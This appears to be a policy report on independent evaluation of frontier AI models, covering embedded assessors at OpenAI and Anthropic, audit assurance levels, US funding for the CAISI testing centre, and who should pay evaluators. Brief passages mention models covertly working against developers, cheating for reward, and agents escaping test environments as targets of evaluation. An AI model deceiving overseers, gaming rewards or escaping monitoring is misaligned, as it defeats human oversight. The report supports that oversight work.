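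Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges compares this with accounting, where such ties could disqualify an auditor.

There is some evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic, its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but METR's staff have less authority, because Anthropic can end their access and a bank can't remove its examiners.

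### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own scope. The organisations may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models, depending on the question.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known terms |
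|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
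| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks from early December |

The assessors publish their own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo's agreement doesn't allow OpenAI to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, a right that *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls an essential part of the agreement.

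Under a further rule, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo might be able to verify this from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in its employees' memories.

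Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. Transluce will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their raw chains of thought. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI.

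Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public has the least other evidence about these models, since no customer can test them. The complete findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have some authority over the company. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it hopes to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

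Several researchers told NPR that OpenAI had promised more than this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

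Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. That seems fair, because the main readers of Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. The findings could make the models safer without a government learning much about them.

An agreed scope has one advantage over open-ended access. Apollo has published the questions it means to answer, so readers will notice if its reports leave one out.

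### How much of this work concerns cyber risk?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced that its embedded evaluators will measure how well a model can hack. OpenAI's four assessments cover alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend, and the safeguards on models during training and internal use. Irregular, the cyber specialist, isn't one of OpenAI's four evaluators. METR's published work from inside Anthropic is about the speed of AI research.

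Some outside evaluations address cyber risk indirectly. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitoring and has provisionally agreed to do so again. Better monitoring could stop the next group of agents from leaving a test environment, but a hospital still wouldn't know whether a criminal could use the finished model against it.

A cyber evaluator embedded in an AI company could answer questions that readers of a test report can't. It could confirm that the company tested the version it later sold, look for successful runs in which the model had cheated, and see whether scores were still rising when the computing budget ran out. These checks would make developers' own scores much more useful to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic could add embedded cyber evaluators to their programmes without any new law.

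### Auditing and the White House Accord

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal system in which private auditors with secure access to non-public information would check developers' claims and compare their practices with agreed standards. An audit would examine the whole company as well as its models, and would cover misuse (including cyberattacks), unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A hacking benchmark would therefore be one small part of it. The auditor would also ask who can use the model without its filters and how easily somebody could steal it.

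The proposal grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

| AI Assurance Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides; mainly covers a particular system | The best of current practice; proposed minimum for all leading developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
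| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

If a company says its filters block requests for exploits, an auditor at AAL-1, the lowest level, might send such requests to the version the company supplied. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read the filters' code, examine records of their use and interview the people who maintain them. Only at AAL-4 could the auditor be confident that the company hadn't prepared a special version for the audit. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, although nobody has formally graded it.

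Audit results would also expire, so a conclusion about the company's filters would lapse automatically if the company changed them. This would suit cyber testing particularly well.

Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect work from such a system. But Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before taking a job at a company they had audited.

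The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September has no comparable publicly known safeguard. In it, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four agreements as fulfilling that pledge. If they do fulfil it, a company can comply by choosing its own evaluators and agreeing a narrow scope with each. The Accord is voluntary, and no public body is known to be responsible for checking the evaluators.

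Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An auditor without an accepted method has to rely on judgement, which outsiders can't check if the evidence is secret.

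Her objection is weaker for hacking ability, because a grading program can confirm that an exploit ran and another evaluator can repeat the test on the same version of the model. There is still no settled way to estimate harm from that score. Auditors could reasonably begin with claims about cyber capability and treat any claim about overall risk as an opinion.

### Who should build which test?

No single kind of organization is best placed to build every test. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo from Oxford's Martin School by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four options. A government institute can build the test itself or hire experts to build it jointly. A government, foundation or company can fund an outside group to work independently. Or the AI company can build the test, which is cheap and uses its expertise well but gives it a conflict of interest.

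The memo's nine criteria include the skills required, the secrecy of the information, the urgency of the test, access to the model, cost, and whether the builder has good reason to prevent the harm. The authors recommend first identifying who can build the test, then choosing the most suitable candidate. They warn that outside evaluators can have a conflict of interest too if they depend on AI companies for future business.

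A government that wants a public benchmark of how well models find and repair flaws in open-source software has good reason to give outside groups grants to build it. The work needs expert programmers, whom universities and security companies have, and involves nothing secret. The same tasks can be used to test many models, so the builders don't need special access to any of them. Independent groups could also try different designs and check one another's results. The government would have less control over quality, so it should have someone inspect the tasks and grading before relying on the scores.

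A government body should lead any test built on classified attack methods, mainly because of secrecy. If it lacks the skills, it should use contractors with security clearances. Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult for private companies, and impossible for the most sensitive material in some fields. In the United States, the NSA would have to supply the attack methods, but the Commerce Department's testing centre could help design the scoring.

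The memo warns against exaggerating how often evaluators need clearances. Its example is biology, where much of the testing can use harmless tasks that require similar skills. The same often applies to hacking. To test whether a model can move through a company's network, evaluators can use publicly known techniques. They need classified ones only if the answer depends on a secret method.

**Checking safeguards** is the hardest case, because the company knows how its filters work but also has the strongest reason to want a good result. It can test every change to the filters overnight, while an outside team may need weeks of trial and error on each model, and access to details that the company would rather keep private.

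An AI company could sensibly build the routine tests itself, while an outside evaluator or a government institute builds the attacks used to decide whether the safeguards pass. The company shouldn't see those attacks beforehand, since it could train the model to refuse exactly those requests. It should get them afterwards so it can fix the weaknesses.

Open-weight models need a different test because anyone who downloads one can retrain it. Thurnherr and colleagues say that the people building the test therefore need to be able to retrain the model too. A high refusal rate in the original version would offer little assurance if a few hours of retraining could remove it.

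### Scale's division of labour

Scale AI, a company that sells evaluations, proposes a simpler plan in *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), with outside evaluators as "the backbone". The evaluators build the benchmarks, run the tests and report to the government. Agencies choose the risks to examine, contribute their expertise and decide what the results mean. Developers provide early access and get findings they can act on. Scale has worked with the Commerce Department's testing centre in roughly this way since February 2025.

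Scale's plan would give much of the work to companies like itself, but that alone doesn't make the plan wrong. It is close to the joint development that Thurnherr and colleagues describe, and it would let the government use specialists it can't hire. The main difference is that Scale makes outside evaluators the normal choice for the technical work, while under the Oxford criteria a test could go to the government, an outsider or the developer, depending on what it involves. The Oxford approach is more convincing for tests built on classified attack methods.

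Scale also wrote in May that the United States couldn't assess a new Chinese model within days. In July, CAISI and UK AISI completed a partial assessment of Kimi K3 in a week, which suggests that Scale was partly right about capacity but underestimated government testers.

Scale complains that developers control what evaluators test and what the public learns, yet its plan relies on voluntary access agreements like the ones CAISI already had. Scale says this is an advantage because the plan needs no new law, but a developer could still refuse a proposed test it disliked.

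A government that hires outside evaluators would still need officials with the expertise to find the kind of loophole that CAISI found in its own benchmarks.

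## How much public money does testing get, and how much does it need?

In the United States, most of the government's expertise in testing AI models is at CAISI, and Congress gives the centre up to $10 million a year. That money has to cover work on biology, chemistry and foreign models as well as hacking. Estimates of what the centre needs range from about $26 million to $100 million, largely because people disagree about what it should do.

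### Permission and money

Congress funds a programme in two steps. An authorisation is a law that sets up the programme and permits spending on it, often up to a stated sum. An appropriation is a law that provides the money, usually for one fiscal year, which runs from October to September. An authorised programme has no money to spend until Congress passes an appropriation for it.

Congress can also pay for work that has no authorising law of its own, as it does with CAISSI, which the Commerce Department set up and has twice renamed without an act of Congress. Congress sometimes authorises a large sum and then appropriates much less.

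The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants the centre to be larger, has published the most detailed estimate of the centre's needs. The table shows that estimate beside the official figures.

| Figure | Amount a year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| All of NIST's AI work, fiscal 2026 | At least $55 million | Appropriated |
| CAISSI's part of that, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
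| President's request for CAISSI, fiscal 2027 | $27 million | No final law as of 9 December 2026 |
| House bill H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Authorisation only; approved in committee |
| Amendment to H.R. 9363 | $100 million | Withdrawn |
| IFP's estimate of what CAISSI needs | At least $84 million | Proposal |

The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law gives NIST's AI work "no less than" $55 million and CAISI "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. NIST's whole budget that year was $1.847 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, so CAISI's share was at most about half of one per cent.

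The centre also received $10 million in each of the previous two fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Over those three years the best models went from failing every expert-level hacking puzzle to solving most of them.

IFP estimates the centre's operating budget in fiscal 2026 at about $15 million. That consists of the $10 million appropriation and $5 million from a loan by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government technology. The loan was $10 million for fiscal 2025 and 2026 together, so IFP counts half in each year. Fiscal 2026 ended in September, so the centre probably has less than $15 million now. The loan may also have to be repaid. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, proposed an amendment to H.R. 9363 that covered reimbursing loans, but withdrew it.

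UK AISI has about £66 million a year. ABC News puts CAISSI's $10 million at roughly one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. That share is a poor guide to need, because a practice network costs about as much to build in a large country as in a small one. Comparing the two budgets directly is more useful, since the institutes test many of the same models. But the budget gap may not explain all of the difference in what they publish, because the administration told CAISSI in June to stop publishing its assessments.

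### What H.R. 9363 would do

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act in June 2026 with a Democratic co-sponsor, Valerie Foushee. The bill would establish the centre in law within NIST and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. A future Commerce Secretary could then reorganise the centre but couldn't abolish it while the law was in force.

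The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee later amended, lists the centre's duties. The centre would evaluate American models and those of foreign adversaries, including for cyber risk. It would test protections against jailbreaks, theft and tampering, help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards, and compare American AI with its rivals. Developers could sign voluntary agreements for classified or unclassified evaluations.

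Two provisions address problems the centre has had this year. One would give its director a seat in any White House interagency process on AI policy and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. CAISSI had little influence on the June decision to restrict Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and a guaranteed seat might have given it more. The other would give the centre 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers. The threshold for covered frontier models under the executive order is secret, so the government could end up with a public definition and a classified one for much the same models.

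Other provisions would leave the centre weak. It would have no power to regulate or enforce. It could publish its evaluations but wouldn't have to, so the bill alone wouldn't end the silence that began in June. It would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. These terms should make developers more willing to cooperate, but they would also give them some control over what the public learns.

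The bill authorises $20 million a year for six fiscal years, or $120 million in all. But the centre's legal basis would expire five years after the bill became law, so Congress would have to renew it for all of the final year's money to be spent.

The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 in late June. Members added three tasks but no money for them: standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models work, and assessments of AI that does AI research by itself.

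Obernolte proposed raising the authorisation to $100 million a year. He called $20 million "insufficient" but withdrew his amendment and acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want the question to endanger the bill. Lofgren said she would have supported the amendment. Leading members of both parties wanted to spend more, so the obstacle in committee was mostly uncertainty about the right number.

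The bill doesn't appear to have reached a vote in the full House by early December. Obernolte is also working with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on a broader draft that would give the centre a legal basis and override many state AI laws. But that would tie an idea with unanimous support in committee to a much more contentious one.

### The 2027 budget

The president's request of $27 million consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion. IFP says the expansion would pay for rapid testing of leading models, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. The administration prepared the request before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even so, the request is $7 million more than H.R. 9363 would authorise in its current form.

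Neither chamber has settled the figure. The House Appropriations Committee approved its Commerce Department spending bill in May. According to the committee's Democrats, the bill provides $725 million for NIST's research and measurement programmes, not counting local projects. The Senate Appropriations Committee released its version in November. The opening summary of its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports NIST's AI work in general terms but doesn't mention the centre.

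The broader totals still affect CAISSI, because its funding comes out of NIST's budget. The Senate bills would keep most civilian research funding near its 2026 level, while the president asked for deep cuts, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. If Congress more than doubled CAISSI's budget but cut the rest of NIST's, the centre could lose some of the help it gets from NIST's statisticians and security specialists.

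As of 9 December, Congress had not passed a final 2027 funding law for the Commerce Department, and a temporary measure was funding the government until midnight on 11 December. The House was about to vote on extending that measure to 19 March 2027, while the Senate was preparing a larger package (The Straits Times, *US House tees up vote to avert shutdown*, 2026). The House plan includes full-year budgets only for military construction, veterans and Congress itself (Rosenberg, *Johnson Pushes Narrow Funding Plan as Thune Races to Finalize Megabill*, 2026). The Senate package would fund agencies only into early 2027.

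Such extensions normally keep agencies at existing funding levels (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). CAISSI would therefore probably continue at about $10 million a year until at least March, almost a year after the Mythos announcement. Congress can make exceptions, and the White House has asked for several, including money for missile defence and fighting wildfires.

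### Taking the $84 million apart

IFP listed the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary have given the centre, then estimated how many staff each would need. It spoke to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at UK AISI and similar bodies. The last three rows below follow from the percentages IFP gives for computing, contracts and overhead.

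| Part of the estimate | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million |
| Leadership, support staff and overhead | About $19 million |
| Contracts and grants | About $7 million |
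| Computing | About $6 million |

Most of the money would pay for staff. IFP assumes that each employee costs about $350,000 a year. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. At that rate, the estimate implies about 185 employees. IFP uses the same figure for everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

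The estimate covers more than cyber testing. It includes $38 million for developing and running evaluations of every kind, with hacking among the subjects. Much of the rest would pay for work such as sending experts to international standards meetings and helping to set up a centre where companies share reports of AI-enabled attacks.

IFP also estimated that a limited version of the centre would cost $26 million. This version would still run the main tests on new American and foreign models, including tests for cyber risk, but would do much less with industry and other governments. If the main aim is to learn how well new models can hack, $26 million is therefore the figure to compare with the current $10 million, and it is close to what the president requested. The case for $84 million also depends on the value of the centre's other work.

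Both figures are probably too low for cyber, because IFP expects most tests to last for many years once built, so the engineers who build them can move on to other work. That may be true of some biology tests, but ExploitBench became too easy for models within four months, and models solved Zero Energy the first time UK AISI used it. A centre that has to replace its hardest cyber tests every year will need those engineers permanently.

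IFP's comparison with the cost of one F-35 fighter jet shows that the government could afford $84 million, but not that the centre would spend it well. IFP has also campaigned for this money. It and 25 other organisations, including Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, signed a letter from the AI policy campaign group ARI (2026) asking Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI.

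### What one cyber evaluation costs

No government appears to have published the full cost of a single cyber evaluation, but the cost of some parts is known.

Model usage is often the cheapest part of testing. Testing Mythos Preview on ExploitBench cost about $25,000, and twelve attempts on Zero Energy come to about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost. IFP's computing budget of nearly $6 million would pay for more than 200 tests at the ExploitBench price.

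Careful elicitation can use up that money quickly. To check whether a model's score is still rising, an evaluator might run the test at the standard budget, at three times that budget and at ten times. Together, the three runs would cost 14 times as much as the standard run alone, or $350,000 for a model as expensive as Mythos Preview. The whole computing budget would then cover about 16 such models on one benchmark.

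**Building a cyber range** costs much more than running models on it. UK AISI hasn't published what it paid for Zero Energy. At IFP's rate of $350,000 a year each, five people working on a range for five months would cost about $730,000, more than 300 times the cost of the model usage for the dozen runs. The team size is hypothetical, but even a team of two would cost nearly $300,000.

**Expert time** is needed to find out how hard a task is for a person. Timing five experts on The Last Ones, at about 20 hours each, would cost about $19,000 at the same rate, assuming 1,800 working hours a year. The cost may be one reason UK AISI has timed experts on only a minority of its tasks.

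**New test material** also costs money. If a government paid security researchers $10,000 for each of 40 new tasks with a proven solution, matching Google's reward for a working exploit, the set would cost $400,000. The government might need another set within a year.

**Secure facilities** are the least certain cost. The best available guide is the Federation of American Scientists' estimate of $30 million to $75 million for the first year of its plan to use federally funded research centres. IFP's published breakdown has no separate line for a classified testing site, although its allowance for buildings might cover part of one. If Congress wants CAISI to run many classified tests, $84 million may not be enough unless the centre can borrow another agency's facilities.

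A budget increase that paid only for more model usage would therefore leave most of the problem unsolved, because the centre needs people to keep building new tests and to check whether the results mean what they seem to.

### Is more money the right answer?

One objection is that CAISSI would duplicate the NSA's work. The executive order gives the NSA a central role in classified benchmarking, and H.R. 9363 would let CAISSI do classified evaluations too. The bill's requirement that the director avoid unnecessary duplication covers only NIST's own work on AI standards. CAISSI would also have to consult the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon, but that is a weaker safeguard because agencies can consult each other and still build duplicate cyber ranges.

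Some duplication would be useful, since a second team can catch the first one's mistakes, but paying twice to build similar tests is harder to justify. The Economy Act lets one federal agency buy services from another, so the NSA could pay CAISI to run the unclassified tests it needs. IFP treats such payments as a small stopgap, but they would also show whether other agencies value the centre's work enough to pay for it, which an appropriation can't show.

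Hiring is a bigger obstacle. In July Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He added that the government has difficulty recruiting people, especially when they could easily earn more testing models in the private sector. He wants them to come for limited "tours of duty".

H.R. 9363 would let the Commerce Secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring rules and pay them up to the vice-president's salary. The centre could hire others on ordinary terms. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to remove the 15-person limit, again because he didn't know the right number. Fifteen such experts could greatly help a team that builds cyber ranges, but they are a small part of the 185 people that IFP's estimate implies.

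Hiring is difficult, which is a good reason to increase the budget in stages. If the centre could add 30 people a year at $350,000 each, it could spend only about $10 million more on staff in the first year. If its budget jumped from $10 million to $84 million, it would leave much of the money unspent or pay contractors before it had enough staff to check their work. A rise to $27 million would be easier to absorb, but it would still pay for nearly 50 extra people if it all went on staff.

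More money also wouldn't stabilise the centre's leadership. A strong candidate for director may worry more about being dismissed within days than about the salary.

The last objection is that nobody has decided what the centre is for. H.R. 9363 would put most of the centre's present tasks into law without ranking them, and the committee then added three more. Obernolte told Kratsios that the centre would probably need "closer to $100 million a year", but there is no public breakdown of that figure.

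This is a reason to settle the centre's duties first, but not to keep its budget at $10 million. The limited version of the centre would need more than twice that, and the administration, IFP and the bill's sponsor all want an increase. ABC News reports that OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The bill's annual report to Congress would cover the centre's budget, goals, measures of success and staff shortages. Congress could use it to decide whether to raise the budget from $27 million to nearer $84 million.

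### Other sources of public money

The Commerce Department could give CAISSI more money without waiting for Congress. NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, and IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can move roughly 70% of that. Raising the centre's budget from $10 million to $84 million would take a little under 10% of the money they can move. Other NIST laboratories would get less, and the "up to $10 million" in the 2026 statement suggests that the appropriations committees might object.

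The department also has a fund, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, for one-time expenses. It would suit a cyber range or secure computers better than salaries, which recur every year. Other agencies could lend employees, and universities could send researchers on temporary assignments, but neither would be enough to run even the limited version of the centre.

In the longer term, a nonprofit foundation could accept gifts on NIST's behalf. The EPIC Act would create one, allowing companies, charities and others to support parts of NIST, including CAISI. The House Science Committee approved an earlier version of the bill by voice vote in June 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it didn't become law. Members have since reintroduced it.

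IFP sees the foundation as a way to pay for fellowships and large partnerships, with Congress still funding the core work. This is a sensible division. A charity could pay for a cybersecurity researcher to spend a year at the centre without affecting any particular result. But the companies with the most money to give are also those whose models the centre tests. If OpenAI funded half the fellowships, a fellow who found a serious problem in an OpenAI model might worry about whether the company would fund them again next year, even if nobody there mentioned it. The foundation could reduce that risk by refusing developers' money for anything connected with testing, though it would lose some of its richest potential donors.

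Companies can also help in kind. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it made through a partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). A similar arrangement for cyber could save the centre much of the cost of building a test. The centre would still need its own staff to look for loopholes and decide whether the benchmark measured the right thing.

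Developers can also supply free model usage. Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing were worth up to ten times CAISI's annual appropriation, so giving government testers a few hundred thousand dollars' worth would cost the company very little. But the company supplying the credits can decide when they run out, and a test that stops early may make the model look less capable than it is. So CAISI needs enough money of its own to continue a test after the free usage ends. It also needs money for computers to run open-weight models such as Kimi K3, since it can't depend on a Chinese developer to provide the computers.

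## Who should pay outside evaluators?

A developer that pays an outside evaluator has more influence than one that gives CAISI free model usage, because it can give next year's contract to another evaluator. If a developer both chooses and pays the evaluator, the evaluator may lose work by reporting unfavorable results.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer. If the evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the developer will hire it again. If it softens the report, the chance is 90%. Softening the report therefore adds 0.4 × $2 million, or $800,000, to the evaluator's expected income. The evaluator can do this without lying, by stopping the tests while the model's score is still rising and truthfully reporting that the model failed the task.

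### Where evaluators get their money now

Some evaluators don't accept fees from developers. Transluce takes none for its work at OpenAI, and the outside investigators took none after the attack on Hugging Face. Others, such as Irregular and Scale AI, are businesses that sell evaluations. Governments, including the European Commission, also buy outside help.

An evaluator that takes no fee still needs the developer to supply the model, and often the computing power to run it. The developer can punish that evaluator by declining to provide the next model.

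Most contracts are private, so outsiders can't tell how much of an evaluator's income comes from one developer. Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, as well as standard terms of engagement so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

### The Gujarat trial

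The best evidence that the payer matters comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the rules otherwise looked strict. Auditors had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate for a false report.

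Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. Their study covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 to follow new rules for two years, while the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
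- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (roughly $900), enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings at the same places, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

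Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Under the new rules, such false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

The result wasn't due to better auditors. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the difference remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. Higher pay alone probably doesn't explain it either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant, while the average payment rose by only 21,000.

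The trial can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with some backchecks. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

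### What carries over to AI

Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for the old audits, less than a proper audit cost for most of them, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the readings. An AI evaluator can save money in a similar way by limiting a model's attempts or computing budget. This also makes the model look less capable, which may please the developer. If evaluators compete on price, the cheapest evaluator may also be the most lenient.

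Backchecks would suit cyber tests because a second team can run the same tasks on the same version of a model and have a program grade the results. In the invented example, suppose another team repeats 20% of the evaluator's assessments, and getting caught costs the evaluator $5 million in lost work. Softening a report then has an expected cost of $1 million, which is more than the $800,000 it brings in. If the other team repeats only 10%, the expected cost falls to $500,000 and softening becomes profitable again. If somebody other than the developer assigns the evaluator, softening no longer brings in the $800,000, and a lower rate of checking may be enough to deter it.

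Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms and hundreds of plants in the study, so a plant had little influence over an auditor's future work once the lottery was in place. But few organisations can test a leading AI model's hacking skill, and they would work with the same few developers repeatedly. An evaluator might go easy on a company that could later offer it a consulting contract or hire its staff.

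Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant, close it, or have its electricity cut off. It kept the harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which probably explains why they reduced their pollution the most. American developers face no comparable penalty under the voluntary testing framework. Changing who pays evaluators might therefore produce more honest reports without making any model safer.

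The trial is good evidence for separating an auditor's income from the plant it audits. But because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, it is much weaker evidence on whether an industry that pays into such a pool would interfere with it.

### The comparison with credit ratings

A company that sells bonds usually pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay them. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) calls this the closest analogy to developers paying their own evaluators and says the arrangement undermined public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

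Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of conflicts of interest at credit rating agencies. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two groups of staff at one agency that rated complex bundles of debt. The staff who monitored these products after their sale judged them more accurately than the business-oriented staff who rated them, and the gap between the two groups' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by bond issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

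This evidence is weaker than a randomised trial because the agencies may have differed in other ways. But when AI evaluators estimate how much harm a model will do, their work is closer to issuing ratings than to measuring pollution. A second engineer can check a chimney's emissions within days, but ratings and harm estimates are forecasts, and a biased forecaster can defend almost any answer for a long time. Independent payment therefore matters even more when evaluators judge overall risk than when they count successful exploits.

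### Five ways to pay

| Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can end the contract | How the money grows with the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, directly | The developer | The developer | Each new test brings a new fee |
| All developers, through a pooled levy | The body that runs the pool | The same body | Automatically, if the levy includes a charge per model |
| Developers, through fees to a public agency | The agency, which may do the work itself | The agency | Automatically, if the law lets the agency keep the fees |
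| A government, by contract | The contracting agency | The agency, or legislators who cut its budget | Only when the agency finds more money |
| A charity or private donor | The donor chooses the group; the group often chooses its projects | The donor, usually when the grant ends | Only when donors give more |

**Direct payment** is the quickest to arrange. A developer with a launch next month can hire a specialist this week without waiting for a new law. Better terms could reduce the evaluator's conflict of interest. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit-rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront. An AI evaluator could likewise insist on its whole fee upfront. That would protect this year's income, but the developer could still choose another evaluator next year. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel because of a result would offer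 more protection.

**A pooled levy** is the closest to the Gujarat design. Suppose each of six developers pays $5 million a year towards building tests, plus $1 million for every model it submits. The pool would receive $42 million if they submit 12 models between them and $54 million if they submit 24. The annual payment matters because the next cyber range has to be built even in a year with few launches. Charging only per model would also give developers a reason to submit fewer.

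Pure random assignment wouldn't work for every test, since an evaluator that specialises in deception may know little about attacking browsers. The pool could instead keep a list of qualified groups for each kind of test and draw from that. It would also need rules against an evaluator selling other services to the developer it has just judged. Who runs the pool matters most, because they choose the evaluators. If the developers run it, they will share the conflict of interest that each now has alone.

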